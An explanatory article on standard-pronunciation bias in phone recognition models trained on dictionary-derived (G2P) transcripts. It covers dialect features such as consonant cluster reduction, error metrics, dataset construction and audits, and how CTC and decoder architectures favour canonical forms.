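# Dialect and sociolect bias in speech recognition trained on dictionary pronunciations

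## Speech sounds, pronunciation dictionaries and dialects

Most automatic speech recognition products turn recorded speech into ordinary spelling, as in dictation or captions. A smaller number of models transcribe the sounds themselves, usually in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), in which each symbol stands for a speech sound. These models learn from many hours of recordings paired with transcripts of the sounds. Few people have the training to make those transcripts by ear, so most developers generate them with software that looks up or predicts how each written word sounds in the standard variety of the language, without processing the audio. Standard-pronunciation bias is the tendency of the resulting models to output the standard pronunciation when the speaker used a different one. It most affects people whose speech differs from the dictionary: speakers of regional and social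 dialects, second-language speakers and people with speech disorders.

### Letters, phonemes and phones

A grapheme is a letter or group of letters that stands for one sound, and the word "cold" has four. English graphemes are an unreliable guide to pronunciation. For example, c has different sounds in "cold" and "cell". The Latin alphabet also has too few letters for the sounds of English, so phoneticians need other tools, as the Cambridge textbook *Sounds of Language* explains.

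A phoneme, written between slashes, is a sound category that distinguishes words in a given language. Changing the first sound of "cold" from /k/ to /g/ produces "gold", so /k/ and /g/ are separate phonemes of English. A phone, written between square brackets, is a speech sound as someone produced it. English speakers release the k of "cold" with a small puff of air, [kʰ], and the k of "scold" without one, [k]. No two English words differ in that puff alone, so both phones belong to the phoneme /k/.

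Specialists also confuse the terms "phone" and "phoneme". *Descriptive Phonetics and Project 3*, lecture notes from linguist David Mortensen's website, remarks that not all speech scientists have mastered the distinction, and cites the Interspeech 2024 conference guidelines, which encourage authors to use both terms correctly. As a result of this confusion, "phone error rate" and "phoneme error rate" often refer to the same measurement.

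Phones can be transcribed in more or less detail. A broad transcription records the vowels and consonants, so "cold" is written [kold] (with one symbol for the vowel, which in most American speech glides from o towards u). A narrow transcription adds diacritics, small marks for finer detail such as the puff of air after some consonants. In *ZIPA*, which presents a family of phone recognition models, Zhu, Samir and colleagues (2025) cite a 1991 comparison by Shriberg and Lof in which trained transcribers agreed acceptably on broad transcriptions but not on narrow ones, even under the most lenient criterion. Zhu and colleagues therefore used broad transcription, with only the 15 most frequent diacritics. So even a perceived transcription, which trained people make by listening, is partly a matter of judgement, though a broad one can at least show whether a speaker pronounced the d in "cold".

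### Dialects, and the rule that shortens "cold"

Linguists often use "accent" for pronunciation alone and "dialect" for a variety that may also have its own grammar and vocabulary (Markl and Lai, 2023, *Everyone has an accent*). A dialect may belong to a region, as Scouse does to Liverpool, while a sociolect belongs to a social group. Pronunciation can also mark class. Britons associate the accent called Received Pronunciation with the upper class and private schools.

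In linguistics, everyone has an accent and the standard variety is a dialect like the others, but in everyday talk only some people "have an accent". Speech technology has tended to follow the everyday usage. Markl and Lai reviewed 94 Interspeech papers from 2004 to 2022 found by searching for "accented". Of these, 37 dealt with second-language speech and 15 with first-language varieties, and some papers referred to speakers with "no accent". This usage causes problems in building datasets, because treating the standard as the absence of an accent makes a dictionary of standard pronunciations look like a neutral record of how words sound.

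African American English is a variety that many but not all African Americans speak. In 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to take it into account in teaching Standard English, and much of the public reaction treated it as slang or broken English. The Linguistic Society of America replied in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) that the variety is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The society added that the distinction between a language and a dialect is usually more social and political than linguistic. Speakers of Swedish and Norwegian, which count as separate languages, generally understand each other, while speakers of some Chinese "dialects" do not.

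One of the rules is consonant cluster reduction, in which a speaker pronounces two consonants at the end of a word as one, so that "cold" becomes [kol]. Lisa Green (2002), in *Phonology of AAE*, calls the condition for this the voicing generalisation. The last consonant may drop when both consonants are voiced or both are voiceless. A consonant is voiced if the vocal folds vibrate during it, as in d, l and n, and voiceless if they do not, as in t, s and k. The d in "cold" can drop because l and d are both voiced, and "fast" can become "fas" because s and t are both voiceless. The t in "paint" stays because n is voiced and t is not.

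Carelessness would not explain why speakers do not reduce "paint". Children follow the condition too. *Impact of dialect use on a basic component of learning to read* (2015) studied children from the Upper Midwest of the United States, using words that included "drank", "sink" and "pink". These end in a voiced nasal followed by a voiceless k, and no child reduced any of them.

Reduction also depends on what follows the cluster. Speakers tend to keep the full cluster before the suffix "-able", as in "acceptable", and to reduce it before a suffix that starts with a consonant, as in "frienly" for "friendly". Green records both outcomes before "-er" and "-ing", as in "colder" and "coler". The word "acting" keeps its t when it means performing on a stage, but can lose it when it means behaving, as in "stop acking silly". Speakers of other American varieties also sometimes say "kin" for "kind",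 but they differ in how often and in which linguistic contexts they do so.

The term "reduction" implies that the speaker starts with both final consonants of "test" and deletes one. Green contrasts this with Ernie Smith's 1998 argument that African American English inherited its syllable structure from West African languages without such clusters. On his account, nothing is missing from "tes", and a speaker who says "test out" has added a t. The full cluster in "acceptable" supports the first account, but the reduced cluster in "coler" weakens that support because a vowel follows there too. A transcriber need not decide between the accounts, since the sounds on the recording are [kol] either way.

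The Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) Pronouncing Dictionary, a standard resource for American English, lists "cold" as K OW1 L D, where the digit marks stress. This dictionary form is the canonical pronunciation. The realised pronunciation is what a speaker produced on one occasion, such as [kol], without the final D. For words that a dictionary lacks, grapheme-to-phoneme conversion (G2P) predicts an entry from the spelling. Dictionaries can also hold variants if somebody adds them. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) wanted to find reduced consonant clusters in 34 hours of interviews from Washington, DC. They gave each word that could lose its last consonant two entries, such as "accept" with and without the final T, and had alignment software choose the one that fitted the audio better.

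### Recognisers that write sounds and recognisers that write words

Suppose a speaker says [kol] and means "cold". A word recogniser, which outputs ordinary spelling, should restore the missing d and write "cold". It needs the rest of the sentence to rule out "coal", which sounds the same when the d is dropped. A phone recogniser, which outputs speech sounds, should write [kol], so restoring the d would be a mistake.

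Word recognisers produce text for dictation, captions and searchable recordings, while phone recognisers transcribe how something was said. *PRiSM* (Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for phone recognisers, gives the example of a child with a speech sound disorder, whose clinician can use a faithful transcription to understand the disorder and plan treatment. It also lists pronunciation feedback for language learners and the identification of languages and dialects. Zhu and colleagues add the documentation of languages that have no written tradition. In the clinic and the classroom, the useful information is how the speech differs from the dictionary pronunciation, so software that transcribes every word in its canonical form would miss a learner's mispronunciations.

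Phone recognisers learn mostly from dictionary pronunciations. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, developers typically take a dataset made for word recognition, use G2P software to convert its written transcripts to IPA, and train on the result. Zhu and colleagues trained their models on 17,132 hours of speech in 88 languages, with phone transcripts produced entirely by G2P software, and tested them against about 33 hours of human transcriptions. Human transcriptions are scarce because reliable phonetic labels require annotators to have substantial training and to agree with each other, according to *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription* (2026). The same paper warns that G2P produces the canonical forms of one particular dialect and may bias models towards them.

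Older word recognisers, and the hybrid systems that still follow their design, work in stages. An acoustic model estimates which phones are present, a pronunciation dictionary links strings of phones to words, and a language model favours likely word sequences. If the dictionary lists only the full form of "cold", the pronunciation [kol] matches "coal" better than "cold". Most current word recognisers do not use a pronunciation dictionary and learn directly from recordings paired with transcripts in ordinary spelling. They also make more errors on some dialects than on others, but a pronunciation dictionary cannot be the direct cause.

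### Counting errors

The usual scores for both kinds of recogniser rest on edit distance: the cheapest set of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one sequence into another. Let D(i, j) be the cost of turning the first i symbols of the reference, the transcript that counts as correct, into the first j symbols of the model's output. Matching against an empty sequence costs 1 per symbol. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

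D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

The first option deletes a symbol of the reference and the second inserts one. The third pairs two symbols and adds c to the distance, where c is 0 if the symbols are identical. To get an error rate, evaluators add up the distances over all utterances and divide by the total length of the references.

Word error rate (WER) applies this to words, with c = 1 for any two different words. It equals (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference. Phone error rate (PER) is the same calculation on phones. Both rates can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of extra symbols.

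PER counts all wrong phones alike. Taguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Automatic Phonetic Transcription into the International Phonetic Alphabet*, objected that confusing two sounds which differ only in a puff of air should cost less than confusing [k] with [a]. They preferred the phonetic feature error rate (PFER). This relies on PanPhon, a software library that describes each phone by 24 features, such as whether it is voiced or whether the lips are rounded. In a common version, which *HuPER* (2026) writes out in full, the substitution cost becomes

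c = (number of features on which the two phones differ) / 24

while an insertion or a deletion still costs 1. The sounds [k] and [g] differ in voicing alone, so confusing them costs 1 under PER and 1/24 under PFER. For a speaker who said [kol], three possible outputs score as follows.

| Model's output | Difference from [kol] | PER | PFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| [kol] | none | 0% | 0% |
| [gol] | g for k | 1/3 = 33% | 1/72 = 1.4% |
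| [kold] | d inserted | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |

PER gives the last two outputs the same score. PFER gives [gol] only a small penalty, even though it turns "cold" into "gold", because the features measure how similar sounds are, not meaning. It counts the dictionary form [kold] as a full error. PFER penalizes the dictionary form less when a dialect replaces a sound instead of dropping it. For example, many speakers of African American English pronounce the th of "bath" as f, and if a model writes the dictionary's th, PFER counts only a fraction of an error.

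Both measures average over every phone in the test, and most phones in most speech match the dictionary. *PEDBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting phonetic errors, argues that a model can score well on them and still miss the few places that matter. Suppose an utterance has 100 phones and the speaker departs from the dictionary once, by leaving the d off "cold". A model that outputs the dictionary form of every word gets a PER of 1%, and so does one that catches the missing d but gets a vowel wrong elsewhere. The score therefore doesn't show whether the output follows the recording or the dictionary, which is the first thing a clinician or a dialectologist would ask.

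## How dictionary-style transcripts are made and what they leave out

Suppose a volunteer reads "It was cold last Sunday" for a speech collection and drops the d of "cold" and the t of "last". G2P software processes only the written sentence, so the training label includes both consonants.

### From written text to a string of phones

Most large speech collections consist of people reading aloud from whole books or short prompts, as in Mozilla's volunteer project Common Voice. The text does not always match the recording. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025), native speakers of around 40 languages checked random samples of 100 sentences per language from Common Voice and two other collections, and found serious problems, particularly in languages with little official or educational use. Transcripts of spontaneous speech can also be more standard than the speech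 was. Goriely and Buttery (2025) converted transcripts of conversations with young children in 31 languages to IPA for *IPA CHILDES & G2P+*, and note that the transcribers often corrected what the children said.

The simplest G2P method is to look up each word in a dictionary such as the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. This fails for words missing from the dictionary, such as rare names and words the speaker broke off halfway.

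Rule-based tools can handle any spelling. Epitran, which covers 92 languages, mostly uses a table of spellings and their sounds. It works through each word, matching the longest spelling in the table that fits. Extra rules before and after this step adjust letters or sounds according to their neighbours. eSpeak, a speech synthesiser for over a hundred languages and accents, has its own pronunciation rules and lists of exceptions. Developers use it for G2P by having it output phones instead of speech, usually through the phonemizer library.

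CharsiuG2P is a neural model, trained on pronunciation dictionaries in many languages, that predicts phones from spelling. Samir, Ahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative Approach for Auditing Multilingual Phonetic Transcript Archives* that nothing restricts it to valid phones. They add that some models of this kind make over four times as many errors on Egyptian Arabic as on Spanish.

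Developers often combine these methods. *A Corpus for Large-Scale Phonetic Typology* (2020) used Epitran's rules for some languages. For others, it took pronunciations volunteers had entered in Wiktionary and trained G2P models on those entries to cover the missing words.

The output then needs cleaning, because different tools use different symbols for the same sound. The keyboard g looks almost identical to the IPA symbol for the same sound but has a different character code, so a model would treat them as two phones. Samir and colleagues found 31,525 keyboard g's in one archive. The archive had 786 distinct phone symbols, of which 330 were invalid or unlikely, though these made up only 3% of the text.

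Tools also differ in which sounds they assign to a language. Goriely and Buttery ran Epitran and phonemizer on the same French transcripts and compared the results with an inventory of French phonemes from Phoible, a database that covers 2,186 languages. The two sets of phonemes differed considerably from the inventory and from each other. In other languages, some differences were only in notation, but others changed the number of phonemes. Epitran splits a Serbian consonant, similar to the j of "jam", into two phonemes. For Portuguese, phonemizer outputs two r-like sounds where the inventory has one.

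Goriely and Buttery's own tool, G2P+, runs one of four existing converters and then applies a hand-made table of replacements for each language. After this correction, the French output lacks one phoneme from the Phoible inventory and has two extra ones, which occur in loanwords such as "sandwich". The correction makes the labels more consistent, but the comparison is a weak test of accuracy because Phoible often has several inventories for one language, and Goriely and Buttery chose whichever was closest to the converters' output. A label can also be wrong for the recording even when all its phonemes belong to the language. The label /kold/ contains only English phonemes, but the speaker left out the d.

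### IPAPack++

Zhu and colleagues built IPAPack++ to train their ZIPA models. It contains 17,132 hours of audio in 8.3 million recordings, which average 7.4 seconds each. Most of the audio comes from Common Voice and from two collections of audiobooks, LibriSpeech and Multilingual LibriSpeech. Fleurs, a collection of read sentences, supplies a few hours each for most of the 88 languages, and separate sources cover Mandarin, Kazakh, Tamil, Javanese, Sinhala and Bengali. Seven languages account for about three quarters of the total. German has about 2,750 hours, while Saraiki, a language of Pakistan, has just over one hour.

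CharsiuG2P and Epitran produced the labels. Zhu and colleagues checked the symbols against Phoible, merged duplicate character codes and simplified phones with more than three diacritics. They then removed recordings shorter than 1 second or longer than 24 seconds, and labels that were very short, very long or too long for their audio. Only that last filter compared labels with recordings, and it compared only their lengths.

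Two trained phoneticians listened to at least ten random samples per language from IPAPack, the predecessor of IPAPack++ (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *The taste of IPA*). They accepted a transcript if the speech roughly matched more than 80% of it. This catches gross failures, but the transcript of a speaker who departs from the dictionary in one phone out of ten would easily pass.

Zhu and colleagues inspected test sets for IPAPack++ and considered G2P transcripts noisy, especially for languages with few resources. To test the models on languages seen in training, they therefore used only LibriSpeech, Multilingual LibriSpeech and the Mandarin collection Aishell-1, whose transcripts they judged to be good. The other languages stayed in the training data.

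### Why developers do not transcribe by ear

Researchers use dictionary-style transcripts mainly because transcribing speech by hand takes so much labor. Goriely and Buttery cite a 2011 estimate that transcribing and aligning the 1,200 hours of speech in the Audio BNC, a collection of recorded British English, would take 120 person-years. At that rate, ten hours of audio per person-year, IPAPack++ would take about 1,700 person-years, and the transcribers would need training in the sounds of 88 languages. Experts did transcribe all of TIMIT, a classic American collection of 6,300 sentences that lasts about five hours. They finished about 100 sentences a week, which comes to more than a year of work.

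*Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription* gathered eight English collections with expert transcriptions, totaling 80 hours from 1,171 speakers. Removing silence, other speakers' voices and faulty sections left 55 hours. IPAPack++, by comparison, has about 2,550 hours of English. According to the same paper, no earlier prominent system reported training on more than five hours of human transcriptions.

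The choice was between a few hours of accurate labels, mostly in English, and thousands of hours of approximate labels in many languages. The approximate labels are attractive for a model meant to work on any language, and they are mostly right for speakers whose pronunciation is close to the dictionary's.

### What the labels leave out

Americans pronounce "crayon" in several ways, including a single syllable that rhymes with "ran" and two-syllable forms with different second vowels. *POWSM* (Li, Chang et al., 2025) notes that the CMU dictionary lists only one pronunciation. A transcript that uses a dictionary's single listed pronunciation is wrong every time a speaker says the word another way.

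Pronunciation also depends on the neighbouring words and on speed. *HuPER* gives the example of "last Sunday", which often loses its t in fast speech, though the G2P label keeps it. Many G2P tools convert one word at a time, so "last" gets the same label whatever follows. Speakers of any dialect may drop this t, so the labels are wrong for everyone some of the time. Errors are more frequent for people whose dialect reduces consonant clusters more often or in more places.

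In at least one case, developers removed dialect variants on purpose. Miller, Karaali and Massey, in *Variation and Synthetic Speech*, describe a lexicon that Motorola built around 1997 for a speech synthesiser. The team merged three dictionaries, including CMU's, which tended to list variants without explaining them, such as two vowels for "caught". A recogniser can use such a list because the audio shows which variant the speaker chose, but a synthesiser has to pick one, so the team tried to remove the sociolinguistic variants and leave one fairly consistent dialect. Where only some dialects distinguish two sounds, as in "witch" and "which", they preferred to keep the distinction so that they could derive other dialects from the lexicon later. They conceded that the result would not match any particular real dialect. A neural network trained on this lexicon supplied pronunciations for missing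 words, so those followed the same artificial dialect.

This was a reasonable design for a synthesiser, and Miller and colleagues added a second stage. Another neural network, trained on hand-labelled recordings of one person, changed the dictionary forms into that person's pronunciation, including dropped t's and d's. G2P pipelines that produce training labels usually have no such stage. eSpeak was also designed to speak with one voice at a time, and it still gives one pronunciation per word when developers use it to label recordings of thousands of people.

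Developers can adjust the output, but without the audio they have to apply the same adjustment to whole groups of speakers. Li and colleagues changed the English labels of IPAPack++ using rules, such as one that marks a puff of air on every p, t and k at the start of a word. Goriely and Buttery used different accent settings for British and North American English and for European and Brazilian Portuguese, but only one accent for each of the other languages. They note that preserving more accents would require the audio or information about each speaker.

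### Errors that more data does not average out

Human transcribers make mistakes too, and some of these depend on their training or first language. But many are random slips, which do less damage. Imagine a transcriber who listens to people saying [kol] for "cold" and writes a d by mistake 10% of the time. Compare this with G2P:

P(label has a d | speaker said [kol] for "cold") = 0.1 with random slips

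P(label has a d | speaker said [kol] for "cold") = 1 with G2P

The transcriber labels about 90 of 100 recordings correctly, or about 9,000 of 10,000. The correct label remains the most common one, and a larger sample makes this clearer. Grapheme-to-phoneme (G2P) software gets every label wrong, whether there are 100 recordings or 10,000. Recording more speakers of the dialect would not fix this if the same software labelled the new recordings, because it would add a d to every new [kol] as well.

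The size of the error depends on the speaker. *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription* compared eSpeak's output with expert transcriptions of five test sets, using a variant of PFER.

| Test set | Speakers | Difference between eSpeak and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Speech Ocean | Mandarin speakers using English | 2.3% |
| ISLE | Italian and German speakers using English | 3.5% |
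| EpaDB | Argentinian Spanish speakers using English | 3.9% |
| TIMIT | Americans from eight dialect regions | 5.0% |
| PSST | People with aphasia after a stroke | 25.8% |

The difference is by far the largest for people with aphasia, a language disorder, whose recordings often contain stuttering or no coherent words. The other rows are harder to interpret. Speech Ocean and ISLE show smaller differences for second-language speakers than TIMIT does for Americans, likely because their transcribers used broad transcription, which resembles G2P output, while TIMIT's recorded finer detail. A foreign accent that replaces one vowel with a nearby one also adds little to the score.

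Systematic errors can also survive quality filters. Zhu and colleagues added 11,851 hours of speech without text, in about 4,000 languages, and labelled it with four of their own models. They discarded the 20% of recordings on which the models disagreed most. This should remove many random errors, but all four models had learned from the same G2P labels, so they could agree on a standard pronunciation that the speaker did not use. *HuPER* warns that training on a model's own labels can amplify systematic errors.

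### When the software does not fit the variety

The errors described so far affect individual words and sounds in languages that the software otherwise handles well. Samir and colleagues looked for languages whose G2P transcripts were unreliable as a whole. They ran two existing phone recognisers on the part of IPAPack that comes from Fleurs, which covers 77 languages, and selected the 22 languages in which the recognisers' output differed most from the G2P transcripts. For each language, a team member listened to 20 recordings and chose between the G2P transcript and a recogniser's. A language failed if the team member preferred the G2P transcript five times or fewer, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good.

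Ten of the 22 languages failed the audit. For Egyptian Arabic, the annotator never preferred the G2P transcript, which often had an a where the speaker said e. Malayalam scored 2 out of 20. Its transcripts regularly missed retroflex consonants, made with the tongue tip curled back, and sometimes had t for d. A second annotator agreed with the first in 43 of 50 cases. The phoneticians who checked ten samples per language by ear for IPAPack had overlooked these errors. Zhu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the audit, attribute such failures to G2P models that are not adapted to the variety in the recordings.

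American English passed with 12 out of 20. In the other eight cases, the annotator preferred the recogniser's transcript. It often captured reduced sounds, such as the weak vowel of "to" in "to fly", where the G2P transcript had the full vowel.

The bad transcripts also harmed recognition of other languages. Samir and colleagues trained two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's word recogniser, to output phones, one on all the training languages and one without the ten that had failed. On 44 endangered languages absent from both training sets, the second version had a 25.7% lower median PFER, despite having less training data. On Punjabi, also absent from the training data, PFER fell by 20.3%, probably because the failed languages included the related language Sindhi. The gain came from removing bad labels, not from training on fewer languages. Removing the failed languages lowered average PFER on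 five held-out languages from 14.1 to 13.2, whereas removing a similar number of randomly chosen languages that had not failed, as a control, raised it to 19.1.

The audit works only where the two transcripts differ. The recognisers that Samir and colleagues used for comparison were also trained on G2P transcripts, so they may have the same bias towards standard forms. If a speaker says [kol] and both transcripts have [kold], the annotator has no better option to choose, and the language can pass the audit even if every recording contains that error.

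## How a model learns to write the standard pronunciation

Models trained on dictionary pronunciations often output [kold] when a speaker says [kol]. Because dictionary-style labels are right about most sounds in most recordings, a model could learn from them what each phone sounds like and transcribe [kol] correctly, even if every "cold" in its training data was labelled with a d. One reason this often fails to happen is that a model can lower its training error by recognising the word and writing the dictionary form. Another is that it learns which sounds usually follow which. Most phone recognisers learn through a training loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which helps explain how this happens.

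### How CTC works

The label for "cold" lists four phones but not their timing. The ZIPA models of Zhu and colleagues produce 50 frames per second, so a half-second word has 25 frames, and the label does not show which belong to the k and which to the o.

CTC deals with this by adding up all the possibilities. For each frame, the model gives a probability to every phone and to a "blank", which stands for no output. An alignment picks one symbol per frame. To turn an alignment into a transcript, the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With only four frames, seven alignments produce [kol] (the dash is the blank):

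kkol, kool, koll, –kol, k–ol, ko–l, kol–

Only one alignment of four frames produces [kold]. With 25 frames there are over four million.

Let x be the recording, y the label, T the number of frames and A(y) the set of alignments that produce y. If pₜ(s) is the probability of symbol s at frame t, then

P(y | x) = Σ p₁(π₁) · p₂(π₂) · … · p_T(π_T), summed over all alignments π in A(y)

loss = −log P(y | x)

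Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all recordings.

Because the formula multiplies the frames' probabilities, the symbol at one frame does not depend on the symbol at another. *Relaxing the Conditional Independence Assumption of CTC-based ASR* (2021) concludes that CTC "cannot model language dependencies between tokens". This is a weakness in word recognisers, and *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) describes the usual workaround of adding a separate language model when decoding. For a phone recogniser it sounds like an advantage, because the model should then transcribe [kol] as [kol] and not add a d on the basis of the k, o and l before it.

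However, the probabilities at each frame come from an encoder, a neural network that in most of these models processes the whole recording. The probability of a d at frame 20 can therefore depend on everything the speaker said before and after. Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether encoders learn to use this context in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*. They trained a CTC word recogniser on 960 hours of audiobooks and ran it on TED talks together with a separate language model. Any preference for certain words that the recogniser has already learned then counts twice, so it helps to estimate that preference and divide it out.

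With no correction, the word error rate was 15.9%. Correcting with estimates of how common each piece of a word is lowered it to between 14.7% and 14.9%, and estimates that also took the preceding pieces into account lowered it to between 13.8% and 14.5%. So the recogniser had learned something about which pieces follow which, as well as how common each one is, even though the formula treats them as independent. The effect was modest, and the outputs were pieces of words, not phones, but a phone recogniser's encoder can learn from context in the same way.

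### Why dictionary labels favour the dictionary form

Consider all recordings that sound like x. Let r(y | x) be the share of them that have the label y, and q(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y. The average loss on these recordings is

−Σ r(y | x) · log q(y | x), summed over all labels y

The loss is lowest when the model's distribution q equals the label distribution r. It exceeds this minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between r and q, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. So training pushes the model to reproduce the distribution of labels, whatever the labels are.

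With perceived transcriptions, the label depends on what the speaker pronounced. With G2P, it depends only on the word. If g(w) is the dictionary form of the word w, then

r(y | x) = Σ P(w | x), summed over all words w with g(w) = y

The best possible model under this loss uses the speaker's pronunciation only to infer which word they probably said, then writes that word's dictionary pronunciation.

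Suppose that in recordings of "It was [kol] last Sunday", the rest of the sentence makes "cold" 90% likely and "coal", whose dictionary form is [kol], 10% likely. The label is then [kold] for 90% of these recordings and [kol] for 10%. The table gives the average loss for this word, using natural logarithms, for a model that follows the word probabilities and for one that follows the sound. The last column assumes that transcribers listened and always wrote [kol].

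| Probabilities the model gives | Loss with dictionary labels | Loss with perceived labels |
|---|---|---|
| [kold] 90%, [kol] 10% | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| [kold] 1%, [kol] 99% | 4.15 | 0.01 |

With dictionary labels, the model that transcribes the sound correctly has a loss almost 13 times as high as the model in the first row. Training on these labels would therefore make it more like the model in the first row.

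Decoding then strengthens the bias. Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol at each frame. A model that gives [kold] a probability of 90% would in effect output it every time, including the one time in ten when the speaker meant "coal" and pronounced it the standard way.

If 80% of the single-word recordings that sound like [kol] are of "coal", the best output for that sound is [kol], and the model transcribes a reduced "cold" correctly by accident. The bias should therefore be strongest in connected speech, where the surrounding words make the intended word easy to predict.

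The effect of dictionary labels also depends on the speaker. If the speaker pronounces the d, recognising the word and transcribing the sounds give the same output, so the recording does not teach the model to prefer either. But if the speaker drops it, training on the dictionary label penalises the model for transcribing the sounds. Adding more speakers of the dialect with G2P labels could therefore make the bias worse.

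This derivation describes the lowest possible loss, which real models do not reach. A model can match most labels by learning only the usual sound of each phone, but it needs more capacity and training to learn the exceptions. Zhu and colleagues observed something similar at the level of whole languages. Portuguese labels often contain the vowel [ɐ], but models tended to write [a], which is more common across languages. Between 300,000 and 500,000 training steps, the Portuguese error of their large CTC model fell from 21.2 to 7.1 on their version of PFER, which is an average distance per recording, not a percentage. They attribute such gains to models memorising each language's conventions, which requires identifying the language from the audio. In *An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition*, Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026) write that models trained only on G2P labels "might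 memorize standard pronunciation" of words in a similar way.

### Learned sound sequences

English speakers know that "brick" is a possible English word and "bnick" is not. Phonotactics are a language's patterns of which sounds can follow others. A model can learn these patterns from its labels and may then replace an unusual sequence with a more common one. If a second-language speaker said [bnɪk] for "brick", the model could therefore write the dictionary pronunciation even if it had not memorised the word.

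Memorised words and phonotactics can have different effects. English allows the sequence [kol], which is how people say "coal", so phonotactics alone gives little reason to add a d. Recognising the word as "cold" does give a reason.

How directly a model can use earlier sounds depends on its architecture.

| Architecture | What each output depends on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with CTC | The recording | ZIPA's CTC models |
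| Transducer | The recording and the last few phones of the output | ZIPA's transducer models |
| Encoder-decoder | The recording and all earlier output | POWSM |

An encoder-decoder model calculates the probability of a transcript as a product in which each phone depends on the phones already written:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

The decoder is thus a language model for phones that also receives the audio. Conditioning on earlier output makes its transcriptions more coherent but increases its reliance on learned expectations. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of devices that decode speech from brain activity, describes the same trade-off in those devices.

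Languages absent from the training data are useful for studying phonotactic effects, because a model cannot have memorised their words. *How Phonotactics Affect Multilingual and Zero-shot ASR Performance* (2020) used an older design with separate acoustic and language models to vary the strength of the phonotactics without changing the acoustic model. Phonotactics learned from other languages helped only a little, and a phonotactic model that was too strong made recognition of unseen languages worse.

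Zhu and colleagues compared transducers with CTC models trained on the same data. These are the results for their large models, again as average distances per recording. DoReCo and VoxAngeles are collections of speech in languages absent from the labelled training data.

| Model | Training steps | Languages in training | DoReCo | VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer | 300,000 | 3.80 | 7.27 | 0.88 |
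| Transducer | 500,000 | 2.70 | 8.05 | 0.88 |
| CTC | 300,000 | 4.86 | 6.90 | 0.83 |
| CTC | 500,000 | 3.14 | 6.37 | 0.77 |

With more training, the transducer improved on the languages it had trained on but got worse on DoReCo, while the CTC model improved on both. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the transducer learning dependencies between phones that do not hold in other languages. That is plausible, but transducers also produced quite a few empty transcripts for unseen languages, and this separate failure accounts for part of the gap.

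The architecture made almost no difference on variation within English. After 500,000 steps, the large transducer scored 3.94 on Buckeye, a collection of American conversations that phoneticians transcribed by ear, and the large CTC model scored 3.93. On second-language English, the transducer scored 3.63 and the CTC model 3.69. If dependence on earlier output were the main cause of standard-pronunciation bias, the CTC model should have done clearly better on these recordings. The labels, which were the same for both models, are probably a more important cause.

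Some comparisons with encoder-decoder models show a larger difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained one model with both a CTC output and a decoder. On accented English, its PFER was 13.2% with the decoder and 10.8% when run without it. But decoders can also perform poorly on long recordings. On one of the three test sets, in which speakers read a paragraph, POWSM had a PFER of 27.6%, compared with 10.0% for POWSM-CTC, a version without a decoder. On the other two sets, the gaps were only 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points. The PRiSM paper, which reports these scores, attributes the poor result to the decoder's search through long sequences, so much of the difference between 13.2% and 10.8% may be unrelated to phonotactics.

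A decoder can also make unseen languages easier. POWSM had a lower average PFER on them than POWSM-CTC, at 18.7% against 21.9%. Most of that advantage came from Tusom, a language of India, where POWSM scored 22.0% against 32.2%. On VoxAngeles, POWSM-CTC did better, at 15.3% against 17.1%. The sequences a decoder has learned can help when an unseen language shares them.

### Replacing phones with silence

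As part of their work on PRiSM, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much models rely on learned patterns by replacing a chosen percentage of the phones in TIMIT recordings with silence. They could do this because TIMIT's transcripts give the start and end of every phone. They ran each recogniser on the altered audio and compared its output with a reference that contained only the remaining phones. A model that relied purely on the sound would have the same PFER however many phones were missing, while one that filled the gaps would insert phones absent from the reference, raising its PFER.

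All the models started at a similar PFER. As the share of silence grew, POWSM and the ZIPA models did worse than POWSM-CTC and Wav2Vec2Phoneme, a family of CTC recognisers built on models pretrained on untranscribed speech. POWSM and ZIPA also inserted phones at a higher rate as silence increased, so they were writing phones where there was no speech.

POWSM's result fits its architecture, since its decoder can continue a sequence from the phones it has already output. ZIPA's result is more surprising, because the ZIPA models in this test were CTC encoders with no decoder, like the models that did well.

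The likely explanation is that ZIPA used a variant of the loss, consistency-regularised CTC. During training, the software makes two copies of each recording and distorts them differently, typically by blanking out stretches of time and bands of frequency. The loss is

½ · (CTC loss of copy a + CTC loss of copy b) + α · (disagreement between a and b)

where α sets the weight of the last term. The disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs, frame by frame. When the d of "cold" is missing from copy a but present in copy b, the model can lower the loss by giving d a high probability in both. In other words, the loss trains the model to fill gaps from context. This makes a recogniser more robust to noise, but it also makes it insert sounds that are not in the audio. Ordinary CTC with blanked-out audio has some of the same effect, because the label still contains the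 missing phone, but it lacks the frame-by-frame pressure to agree.

The comparison is not a controlled test of this explanation, because ZIPA and Wav2Vec2Phoneme also differ in their encoders, pretraining and data. POWSM-CTC is a closer match to ZIPA because it was trained on the same labelled collection, but its encoder is different too.

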